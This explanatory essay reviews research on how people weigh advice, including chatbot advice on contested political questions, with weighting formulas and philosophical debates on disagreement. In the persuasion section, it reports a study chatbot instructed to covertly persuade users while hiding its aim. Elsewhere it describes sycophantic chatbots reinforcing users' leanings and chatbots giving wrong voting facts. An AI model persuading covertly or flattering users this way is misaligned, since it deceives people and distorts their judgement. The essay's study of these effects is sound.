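# How people weigh chatbot advice on contested questions, and how chatbots should signal their reliability

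## How advice-taking is measured, and what makes a question contested

Advice-taking is how people combine someone else's opinion with their own to reach a judgement. Psychologists have measured it in the laboratory since the 1990s, first with human advisors and lately with chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation. They want to know how far people move towards the advice, and how far they should have moved given how reliable the advisor is. Both are easiest to establish when the question has an answer that someone can look up. A contested question is one on which informed people or political camps disagree. Someone who asks a chatbot such a question often has little to judge the reply by except how sure it sounds and what reasons it gives.

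Suppose a tenant in Massachusetts, in the spring of 2026, asks a chatbot whether rent control lowers rents and whether she should support it. A petition to bring back rent control, capping annual increases at 5% or less, is heading for the November ballot. People do use chatbots this way. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose.

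### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure how much a reply changes someone's mind, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the "judge") first answers a question alone, then sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. Experimenters often ask for a confidence rating before and after the advice, and many reward accuracy to encourage effort.

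Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical version. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances in kilometres between 60 pairs of European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The students believed that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the same task. The advice actually came from a program that raised or lowered each student's first estimate by between 5% and 75%, so the experimenters could control how far the advice was from that estimate.

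The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 200 km, sees advice of 300 km and settles on 230 km has moved 30 km of the 100 km toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.30. The final answer is 70% the person's initial estimate and 30% the advice, since 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 230. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it.

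A weight of 0.30 is too low if the advisor knows much more than the judge, and too high if the advisor is guessing. In studies with human advisors, judges usually show egocentric discounting, which means they favour their own first estimate and give advice less weight than its accuracy justifies.

The tenant asked for advice, but participants in most laboratory studies have no say in whether they receive it, according to *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies. People who seek advice are presumably more willing to use it from the start. In the laboratory, the advisor is also normally an anonymous stranger, and the decision takes minutes.

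### What the weight leaves out

The formula gives a negative weight when people move away from the advice. If the first estimate is 200, the advice 300 and the final estimate 190, the weight is −0.10. Schultze and colleagues follow common practice and set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. They put such cases at under 5%, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, which treats them the same way, reports 2.67%. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* drops them instead. Its version of the formula uses absolute values, so the move from 200 to 190 would otherwise count as a weight of +0.10.

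Scoring a move away from the advice as zero doesn't matter much for distances between capitals, since few people resent an estimate of how far Rome is from Vienna. It could matter a good deal for rent control, because a landlord who reads a tenants' union's figures and becomes more hostile to the policy would get the same score as a landlord whose view didn't change.

The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. Researchers discard these cases, which made up 0.67% of answers in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* and 2.33% in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia to a control group. Yet when advice lay closest to their own estimate, the students in Schultze and colleagues' first experiment became more confident in that estimate, even though they left it unchanged about 80% of the time, which gives a weight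 of zero. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice got further away and was gone at a distance of about 35–40%.

That finding is relevant to chatbots that go along with their users. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins whom NPR interviewed, worries that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A study that measured only the weight of advice would detect no effect in such a conversation.

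Averages can also hide how individuals respond. If three people in ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.30, though nobody moved 30% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits this warning to the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, and Himmelstein (2022) built a model around it. In his model, people first make a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then work out how far to move. Advice that sounds surer might therefore raise the mean weight by leading a few people to adopt it instead of declining it, while everyone else responds as before.

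In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose replacing the ratio with a statistical model that predicts people's final judgements from their first estimates and the advice. The coefficient on the advice is its weight. Because the method doesn't divide by the distance between estimate and advice, it avoids dividing by zero when the two are identical. Most published results still use the ratio.

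Many questions don't have numerical answers, so researchers can't calculate what share of the distance toward the advice a person moved. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person with a given profile earned more than $50,000 a year, and for a confidence rating from 1 to 7, both before and after advice from one or more AI systems. With data like these, researchers count how often people who at first disagreed with the advice switched to it, or measure how much their confidence changed. Counting switches misses shifts that don't change the answer, such as from "surely not" to "probably not", even though these may be large.

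### Facts, forecasts, values and mixtures

The tenant asked about rents and about her vote, and different evidence would show whether the chatbot had advised her well on each. Contested questions come in four kinds.

*Disputed facts.* Whether rent control lowers rents is a factual question with a fairly good answer, once the user specifies whose rents she means. In *Rent Control*, a review published by a British free-market think tank, Kholodilin (2024) reports that 56 of 65 studies of controlled dwellings found that controls lowered rents, while 14 of 17 studies of uncontrolled dwellings found that controls raised them. So "yes" is a fair summary for someone who already has a controlled flat but a poor one for someone still looking. Feedback on such facts is possible but slow, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The evidence comes from studies that accumulate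 over decades, and hardly any user will check an old chat against them.

Forecasts with a date and a definite outcome give the best feedback of any contested question. In the spring, the tenant might also have asked whether the petition would survive its challenge in court. Axios' *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question* (2026) reports that the state's top court threw the petition off the ballot in June because its wording violated the state constitution. But a single result is weak evidence about a probability, so a chatbot that had put the petition's chances at 70% might still have been giving good odds. Conditional forecasts give worse feedback because the condition may never be met. The ruling made it impossible to test, for example, a prediction that the cap would reduce building in Massachusetts if voters passed it.

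An example of a *value question* is whether the security of people who already have a home should count for more than the chances of people who are looking for one. No study or event can show that an answer is right. The tenant may come to regret her answer, or notice that it conflicts with other things she believes. That is useful evidence of how well the advice fits her values, but not of its accuracy. Kholodilin, a critic of rent control, likewise describes the question of whether more home ownership or less inequality is a good result as a matter of "political value judgements rather than economics".

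*Mixtures.* Whether to support the cap depends on facts, forecasts and values, and feedback can show whether advice was right only about the facts and forecasts. Advice can also overclaim most easily on such questions. Fortune (2025) writes that economists "universally, hate rent control" and cites a 2012 poll in which 2% of leading economists saw a positive impact. *Rent Control* (Pinto and Peter, 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, reproduces the poll's narrower question, which was whether local limits on rent increases had improved the "amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing". An economist could say no and still favour a cap to help sitting tenants. *Toward a Rent Freeze for New York City* (Chan, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this case, recommending a freeze as immediate relief for renters, a growing share of whom spend more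 than half their income on housing. A chatbot that told the tenant "economists say you should vote no" would be presenting a finding about supply as a verdict on the policy.

Most advice research uses questions with known answers because it needs them to score accuracy. Some evidence suggests that people behave differently on questions without known answers. Tsuchiya and Baba discuss an earlier study of societal issues, in which people did not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign that the agents were right. They suggest that on such issues participants may care more about matching what they think is the norm than about being correct.

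### Reliance, calibration and discrimination

People over-rely on advice when they follow it but would have done better to discount or check it, and under-rely when they discount advice they would have done better to follow. Where a right answer exists, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. The count can misjudge individuals, since someone who follows an excellent advisor on the rare occasion it is wrong has still judged well, but over many questions it shows whether people rely on advice too much or too little. This method doesn't work for pure value questions, which have no answer key, though a voter can still over-rely on a chatbot by letting its priorities replace her own.

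An advisor can help people decide when to rely on its advice by saying how sure it is, in a number or in words. This stated confidence can be judged on two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so the claims a calibrated advisor makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

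An advisor can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose advisor A answers 100 questions, says it is 75% confident each time, and gets 75 right. A is perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check only some of the answers can't use A's confidence to decide which ones to check.

Advisor B also gets 75 right out of 100. B says "95%" on 60 of the questions, of which 57 are right, and "45%" on the other 40, of which 18 are right. B is also calibrated and no more accurate overall, but a user who checks only the 40 doubtful answers will catch 22 of the 25 errors. If B inflates its confidence, saying "99%" in place of "95%" and "80%" in place of "45%", the user can still tell which answers to check first, but not how likely those answers are to be wrong. A user who believes the "80%" will accept many wrong answers.

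*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge-advisor experiment with this difference built in. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. Two of the advisers matched the participant in average accuracy and average confidence. One adviser's confidence rose and fell with its accuracy (a correlation of about 0.7), while the other's was unrelated to it (a correlation of about zero). Participants saw the right answer after every trial, with 54 trials per adviser, so they had a chance to notice the difference. The tenant asking a chatbot about rent control gets no such feedback. It is also impossible to measure calibration or discrimination for advice on values, because both require knowing which answers were right.

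### Advice and persuasion

Much of the evidence on chatbots and political opinion comes from experiments in which nobody asked for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations from experiments that set AI against human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four commercial models instructed to persuade argued for immigration or against a higher minimum wage. Unlike a persuader, who has picked a side beforehand, an advisor is, at least in principle, trying to help the person decide and could end up on either side.

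People react to that difference when they can see it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. It was instructed to argue for a set position with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Support for the position rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about the same (13.1 points) when a prominent label said that the content came from an AI, which is unsurprising because 98–99% of participants already knew that. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its purpose, the rise was only 6.3 points.

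These shifts are not weights of advice. The chatbot argued for a direction without naming a point on the scale, so the 12.6 points cannot be expressed as a share of the distance to its advice. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, and the researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade, so an ordinary answer to an ordinary question may well move people less.

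One experiment with actual advice suggests that a model's own leaning need not carry over to the people it advises. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking with an AI advisor, a human advisor or nobody. Donations did not differ among the three groups, even though the model gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself. The contrast with the persuasion studies is loose, because those studies measured attitudes on survey scales rather than donations.

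The boundary is less clear in ordinary use. ChatGPT declined to tell Johnson how to vote, but McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found chatbots recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong shortly before the same election. A chatbot's operator can also give it instructions that users never see. The chatbot that moved British participants 12.6 points had been instructed to persuade them without appearing to.

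## Theory: how much weight an advisor deserves

Whether a weight of 0.30 is too low depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the person asking, and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. For numerical estimates, these two factors determine the best weight exactly.

### Two estimates of one number

Suppose a person and an advisor each estimate the same quantity. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs high or low on average, though any single estimate will miss. Let $s_1$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's own errors, $s_2$ the spread of the advisor's errors, and $r$ the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means that one person's mistake gives no clue to the other's. If the person gives the advice a weight of $w$, the average squared error of the final estimate, known as its error variance, is

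$$(1-w)^2s_1^2+w^2s_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\,s_1s_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w^*=\frac{s_1^2-r\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2}$$

Bates and Granger found this solution for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts.

If the person's and the advisor's errors have the same spread, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 at any error correlation r below 1. The correlation changes only how much the person gains. Averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2, so it halves the variance at r = 0 but cuts it by only 10% at r = 0.8. Two equally well-informed friends who read the same newspapers should still average their estimates, but they should expect only a small gain in accuracy.

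Halving the variance shrinks the typical error by about 29%. In practice, people can come fairly close to that gain. Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* cites an earlier experiment in which people cut their error by about 20% after seeing one estimate from a randomly chosen fellow student.

If the person's spread is 20, the advisor's is 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the advisor is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The person's own estimate should still get a fifth of the weight, although it is much less accurate, because its errors partly cancel the advisor's. The table shows the error variance at different weights, again with a spread of 20 for the person and uncorrelated errors.

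| Weight on advice | Advisor equally accurate (spread 20) | Advisor more accurate (spread 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 232 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 272 | 80 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 |

A weight of 0.30 captures 84% of the available improvement when the advisor is an equal (168 of 200), but only 61% with the better advisor (195 of 320). Egocentric discounting therefore loses little accuracy when the advisor is an equal, but much more when the advisor is an expert.

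Correlation matters more when the spreads differ. If r = 0.5 in the second case, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 to 1. The person's error then consists of the advisor's error plus extra noise, so the person's estimate adds no information. Conversely, an advisor who starts from the person's guess and adds noise deserves a weight of 0. A sycophantic chatbot that echoes its user's estimate is close to this case.

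In practice nobody knows the spreads or the correlation, and estimating them introduces new errors. *Forecast combinations* reports that simple averages are hard to beat, partly for this reason, and that weights that ignore correlations often do better than weights meant to account for them. So giving the advice half the weight is a decent default when a person can't tell who knows more, but a poor one when the difference is large and obvious. In the right-hand column, averaging does worse than adopting the advice outright. No weighting removes a bias that both sides share. If both estimates of a rent are $200 too high, any weighted average of them will also be $200 too high.

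### Yes-or-no questions and stated confidence

A petition either survives in court or it doesn't, so a person can adjust their probability that it will survive but can't move to a halfway answer. The adjustment is easiest to calculate in odds.

Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that the rent-control petition will survive its challenge, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot that reached its view independently says it is 90% sure that the court will throw the petition out. If advisors who say this are right 90% of the time, she would hear it nine times as often about petitions that fall as about petitions that survive. She should therefore divide her odds by 9, which leaves 1 to 6, or about 14%. If such advisors are right only 70% of the time, she should divide by 7/3 instead, which leaves about 0.64 to 1, or 39%.

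The calculation assumes, among other things, that her own 60% is sound and that the advisor achieved its accuracy on questions where both answers were about equally common. If courts threw out nine petitions in ten, a chatbot could say "90% sure it will fall" about every petition. Like the advisor who always said 75%, it would be calibrated but wouldn't help her judge this one.

The calculation also assumes that the advisor's evidence doesn't overlap with the tenant's. If the chatbot is calibrated and has taken account of everything she knows and more, her 60% adds no information, and she should adopt the chatbot's 10%. The philosopher Adam Elga describes this kind of deference in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). When he learns that a trusted weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, he puts it at 60% too. But if he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability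 the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. The tenant can ask the chatbot for this kind of revised estimate by typing in any fact she thinks it has missed.

Hearing "90% sure" should thus move her by 46 points in one case and 21 in the other. If advisors who said it were right only half the time, she shouldn't move at all. How much weight the statement deserves depends on its calibration, which she can't judge from the statement itself. This is why researchers audit how often models that claim 90% confidence are right. If she takes an overconfident "90%" at face value, she ends at 14% when the evidence supports 39%.

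### When equals disagree

These calculations all start from a judgement of how good the advisor is. Philosophers have concentrated on disagreement with a "peer", someone who seems exactly as good a judge as oneself.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill with friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two have the same record at this, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen argues that he should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Elga agrees and calls this the equal weight view. To defend it, he imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. One of them assumes a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. Elga finds it absurd that, after enough disagreements, this friend would become almost certain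 of being the better judge just by comparing their opinions.

Elga points out that equal weight doesn't always mean averaging the two probabilities. Under the odds calculation, two people who each reach 70% from separate evidence should both end up at about 84%, while averaging would leave them at 70%. Averaging makes most sense when both have worked from the same evidence, as the diners have.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view gives opinions so much weight that the evidence they are about hardly matters. Suppose two people misread the same weak evidence and become equally overconfident. Once they meet, the equal weight view counts their baseless confidence as reasonable because they already agree. Kelly also imagines a forecasting machine whose signal precedes rain 70% of the time, the same rate at which he and his colleagues forecast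 it correctly. A colleague's opinion and the machine's signal are both evidence because they tend to go with rain, so he sees no ground for letting the opinion override everything else when the signal does not. On his own "Total Evidence View", the original evidence still counts alongside the facts about who believes what.

Kelly (2006) had argued earlier that a person who read the evidence correctly may largely keep their original view when a peer disagrees. Christensen answers that a peer's dissent is new evidence that one has made a mistake, so ignoring it is an error even for the person who was right the first time.

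Part of the dispute is whether one body of evidence can support more than one reasonable level of confidence. Kelly thinks it can. If 0.7 and something slightly lower are both reasonable, two people who hold those views don't need to change them. Christensen replies with the example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis, one giving it a 65% chance of being right and the other 35%. The first doctor's diagnosis calls for an agonising treatment. It would be strange, he says, for the first doctor to grant that 35% is just as well supported and then prescribe the treatment anyway. The example is persuasive when a decision depends on the difference, and less so when the gap is a few points.

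Politics is a harder case because opponents rarely consider each other peers. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls and what part rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of it. Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway. If she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's dissent should make her more confident. Ann is relying on the opinions in dispute, but Elga argues that if she set them all aside, she would have no definite opinion left about how good Beth's judgement is.

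For example, the tenant and a landlord could each read Kholodilin's review and accept the other as an equally competent reader on whether controls lowered rents in controlled flats. But on whether to vote for the cap, the landlord thinks the tenant is wrong about property rights and about how builders respond to prices, and she thinks the same of him. The equal weight view then gives them little guidance on the question where they disagree most. Under Kelly's approach, whoever has weighed the evidence better may hold their view more firmly, but each believes that this describes them, so neither can apply the rule with any assurance.

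Christensen asks more of both the tenant and the landlord. He writes that "disagreement flourishes when epistemic conditions are bad", and he counts politics and morality among the areas where it flourishes. He would have each of them explain their disagreement without using the reasoning in dispute, and lower their confidence if their own error explains it as well as the other's does. This seems the better advice, because each can dismiss the other by pointing to the other's opinions on related issues, and that method can't reliably lead both of them to the truth. The rival camps agree more here than their theories suggest. Elga thinks his view calls for far more deference than most people show, and Kelly finds it quite plausible that most people are too sure of their political opinions.

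The same difficulty arises with chatbots, because Elga's rule allows two users to give identical advice different weights. A user who thinks a chatbot leans the wrong way on taxes and policing may discount its conclusion about rent control, while a user who shares its leanings may defer to it.

The equal weight view can also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some peers reject the view, so anyone who holds it must become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully general version refutes itself, so he exempts disputes about disagreement from the view. The exemption looks convenient, but the problem doesn't affect the restaurant bill case.

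### Deferring on moral questions

Part of the tenant's question is about values, and some philosophers hold that she should be wary of deferring on such a question even to someone who knows the answer. Alison Hills argues for this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), roughly as follows.

1. A reliable advisor's word can give someone the knowledge that an act is wrong, but it can't normally give an understanding of why, which includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases.
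2. Acting well takes more than doing the right thing. It takes doing it for the reasons that make it right, and that requires understanding.
3. So a mature adult has strong reason to work moral questions out instead of taking someone's word for the answer.

In her example, a woman wonders whether eating meat is wrong and asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says it is, and the woman doesn't look into it further. She may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she couldn't explain why.

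In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath notes that deferring to someone else's moral judgement seems odd, while relying on experts about facts does not. The deference is "pure" when the advisor has no advantage in factual knowledge, only supposedly better moral judgement. Her later paper *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) considers a possible explanation. To identify an expert, people need a way to check the expert's accuracy that doesn't depend on their own opinions about the matter. They can check a weather forecaster's predictions against whether it rained, but they have no comparable check for moral advisors. So even if some people do have better moral judgement, others can't easily tell who they are.

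David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), accepts much of what Hills says about understanding but denies that her conclusion follows. He describes a man who, whenever his country debates going to war, at first finds the war justified and years later decides that it wasn't. Each time, a friend of his sees from the start that the war is unjustified. Enoch argues that the man should defer to his friend about the next war, because supporting an unjust war wrongs other people, and they bear the risk if he insists on working it out for himself. The story also partly answers McGrath, because the man has checked his friend's judgement against his own later, calmer judgement, though this is a weaker test than checking a weather forecast against whether it rains.

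In *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), Paulina Sliwa disputes the starting point that moral deference is odd. People ask friends for moral advice all the time, often because they suspect that self-interest is clouding their judgement. When deference does look odd, she argues, it may be because the person is asking about something any decent adult should know, or because the matter is so controversial that there is little reason to think the advisor reliable. She also disputes Hills's second premise, arguing that someone who takes good advice because they want to do right can deserve credit for acting on it.

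Enoch's argument applies well to voting, where mistakes mostly harm other people. But it works only if there is evidence that the advisor judges better, and the tenant has no record of a chatbot's past verdicts on fairness to compare with her own later views. On pure value questions, McGrath's point about checking is therefore the stronger reason for caution. Hills's argument is mainly a reason not to accept a bare verdict. If a chatbot explains how a cap might hurt people who are still looking for a flat, and the tenant sees for herself why this matters, she has gained understanding and is no longer deferring.

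### Discounting as protection

People also discount advice on restaurant bills and calorie counts, where none of these moral worries apply. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which people underused what others knew and four in which they overused it. One explanation, from Yaniv and Milyavsky, is that people know their own reasons but can't see the advisor's. Another is that discounting advice is a sensible habit that looks like a mistake only in the laboratory, because the advice there is honest.

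Under this formula, even rare dishonesty can substantially reduce the weight an advisor deserves. Suppose an advisor is as accurate as the person, both with a spread of 10, except that one answer in a hundred misses by 100 in either direction. The advisor's average squared error rises from 100 to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199. The best weight for the advisor's answer falls from 0.5 to 100/299, or about 0.33.

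Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, got a similar result from simulated evolution. In each of 100 generations, 1,000 agents made 60 decisions, blending their own estimate with another agent's. More accurate agents tended to have more offspring, which inherited the weight their parent placed on its own estimate. When advice was honest, the best weight on one's own estimate was 50%. When advisors gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction 0.6% to 0.9% of the time, agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimate, about what experimenters typically observe in people. Agents also evolved to discount advice when none of it was bad, but some agents expressed the same confidence more strongly than others and listeners misread it. People could misread a chatbot's "fairly sure" in the same way.

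These agents couldn't recognise an implausible answer or learn which advisors to avoid. People can do both to some extent. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports a small experiment in which 17 participants dated historical events with help from two advisors whose advice was generated by the same process. The instructions described one as always honest and warned that the other might sometimes mislead. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information* found that a competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential.

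It is less clear whether distrust explains discounting in general. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised the idea with the psychologists Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in a 2011 exchange about their study, *Exploiting the wisdom of others*. They proposed testing it by paying advisors according to how well their advisees do, to see whether discounting disappears. Mercier replied that it might persist, because human minds may not have evolved to cope with interests that coincide perfectly. That may be true, but it makes the evolutionary account hard to refute.

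The defence justifies giving less than half the weight to a stranger whose motives are unknown, but not applying a fixed discount to every advisor on every subject, which makes people less accurate when the advisor is good. Chatbot users have some reason to be suspicious, since an operator can instruct a model to persuade them without disclosing it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their British participants. That reason is much stronger when somebody stands to gain from the answer, as with how to vote, than when the question is the distance from Rome to Vienna.

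### One advisor for millions

Elga argues that if 99 people you regard as peers independently reach a different answer from yours, their verdict should far outweigh your own. The argument depends on their independence, so if all 99 repeated the same chatbot's answer, they count as one advisor.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. When all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation r, that number cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, any number of advisors is worth fewer than five independent ones, and at 0.8 the limit is 1.25.

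The tenant could easily mistake a repeated opinion for an independent one. Suppose the chatbot is right only 70% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, and she has correctly lowered her confidence that the petition will succeed from 60% to 39%. A neighbour then says he is also 90% sure that it will fail. If she treats him as a second independent advisor of the same quality, she drops again to 22%. But if he got his opinion from the same chatbot, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 39%. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe earlier experiments suggesting that people overrate agreement among those who drew on the same source and underrate independent opinions that conflict.

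Shared errors also affect a whole population, because consulting the same model can make each person more accurate but their average answer less accurate. Suppose a million people make estimates with a spread of 20, and all consult one model with a spread of 10. Each person does best by giving the model a weight of 0.8, which lowers their error variance from 400 to 80. Suppose their answers are then averaged, which is very roughly what an election does with voters' judgements. Without the model, the average would be almost exactly right because people's independent errors would cancel. With the model, their own errors still cancel, but every answer contains 0.8 of the same model error, so the average misses with a spread of 8.

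Discounting the advice would make the crowd's average more accurate but individual estimates less accurate. At a weight of 0.30, the average's error would have a spread of only 3, while each person's error variance would be 205 instead of 80.

Real crowds are not independent, however, because people watch the same news and hear the same campaigns. If the errors in people's own estimates correlate at 0.2, the error in the average of a million unaided answers has a spread of about 9. If everyone gives the model a weight of 0.8, the spread falls to about 8. In this example, the model makes the crowd's average less accurate only when the correlation among people's own errors is below about 0.17. Whether a widely used chatbot makes public opinion less accurate therefore depends partly on how many mistakes people already shared.

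## Experiments with human advisors: weight, confidence and track record

When people can't tell who knows more, giving advice half the weight is a decent default, but in experiments they usually give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 346 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, and found an average weight of 0.39.

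The true average is probably lower. If researchers published every study, the results of small studies would scatter evenly around the average. In this collection they skew towards high weights, and a standard correction suggests that eight studies with low weights are missing. Most experimenters also count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average a little. Himmelstein gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range in earlier work.

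Among the features that Bailey and colleagues compared across all the studies, only the experimenters' description of the advisor had a clear independent effect. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.48 when the description suggested high quality (for example, an expert), 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. Participants' age, gender and culture had no detectable effect.

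A weight of 0.48 is too low for a clearly better advisor, since half is the right weight for an equal. So people may underweight advice from experts more than advice from strangers. They gave almost the same weight to a supposedly poor advisor as to one they knew nothing about.

All these weights measure how people respond to descriptions. Bailey and colleagues could determine the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, so their meta-analysis is weak evidence on whether people follow good advice more than bad.

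In one of its findings, participants who knew nothing about the advisor's quality gave advice a weight of 0.35 on objective questions, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on "subjective or uncertain" ones. "Subjective" here means things like forecasts of share prices and ratings of service providers, not politics. Few people have a settled view of next month's share price, or friends who would be disappointed if they changed their mind about it. The 0.55 may be some evidence of how the tenant would treat a forecast that the petition will fail in court, but it is very weak evidence of how she would treat advice on whether a rent cap is fair.

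### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.39 describes few individual answers well. Soll and Larrick (2009) pointed out that weights tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026) checked this on more than 100,000 answers from 49 judge-advisor experiments. They used Himmelstein's distinction between declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, and outright adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied widely between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

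This changes what an average weight below a half means. Suppose 30% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it, and the other 60% compromise with a weight of 0.48. The average is then 0.39, even though those who compromise give almost the ideal weight to an equally good advisor. The average falls below a half because of the people who decline. An advisor who wanted a fairer hearing would need to persuade them, and moving everyone else a little further wouldn't help.

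In Soll and Larrick's model, choosing one person's opinion outright beats averaging two people's opinions when one of them is much better and the judge can tell which. The result also depends on how much the two people's information overlaps. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* points out that people also use a third method, an unequal weighted average, which this comparison leaves out.

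### Why people favour their own estimate

One explanation is that people don't appreciate what averaging does. Larrick and Soll (2006) start from the arithmetic in *Intuitions about combining opinions*. Suppose one person estimates a distance at 200 km, another estimates 300 km, and the truth is 260 km. Their errors are 60 and 40 km, or 50 on average, while the midpoint of 250 is off by only 10. If the truth is 320 km, both estimates are too low, and the midpoint is off by 70, the same as the average of their errors (120 and 20). The midpoint's error is therefore never larger than the average error of the two estimates, and it is smaller whenever they fall on opposite sides of the truth.

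Larrick and Soll suspected that people often misjudge the value of averaging opinions. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Soll, 2013) reports that people are often sceptical of averaging and prefer to "chase the expert", adopting the opinion of whoever they think knows best. Someone who thinks they know best themselves will keep their own answer.

Misunderstanding can't fully explain this, though. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. They evidently knew how to average, but something about having made one of the estimates themselves often stopped them.

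People may give advice less weight than their own opinions because they know their own reasons but can't see the advisor's, as Yaniv argued in 2004. This would explain why they take more advice on hard questions and on subjects they know little about, where they have few reasons of their own. But the simpler idea that people defer when they feel unsure would explain this too.

Another possibility is that a first estimate distorts how people read later advice. When Yaniv and Milyavsky showed people two, four or eight opinions at once, they heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own, as if judging advice by how close it was to their own guess. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012), participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Those who could not form their own estimate first were less egocentric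 and more accurate. This is the best evidence that the prior opinion itself distorts how people use advice, though it doesn't rule out the explanation based on people's reasons for their estimates, because someone with no estimate has no reasons for it either.

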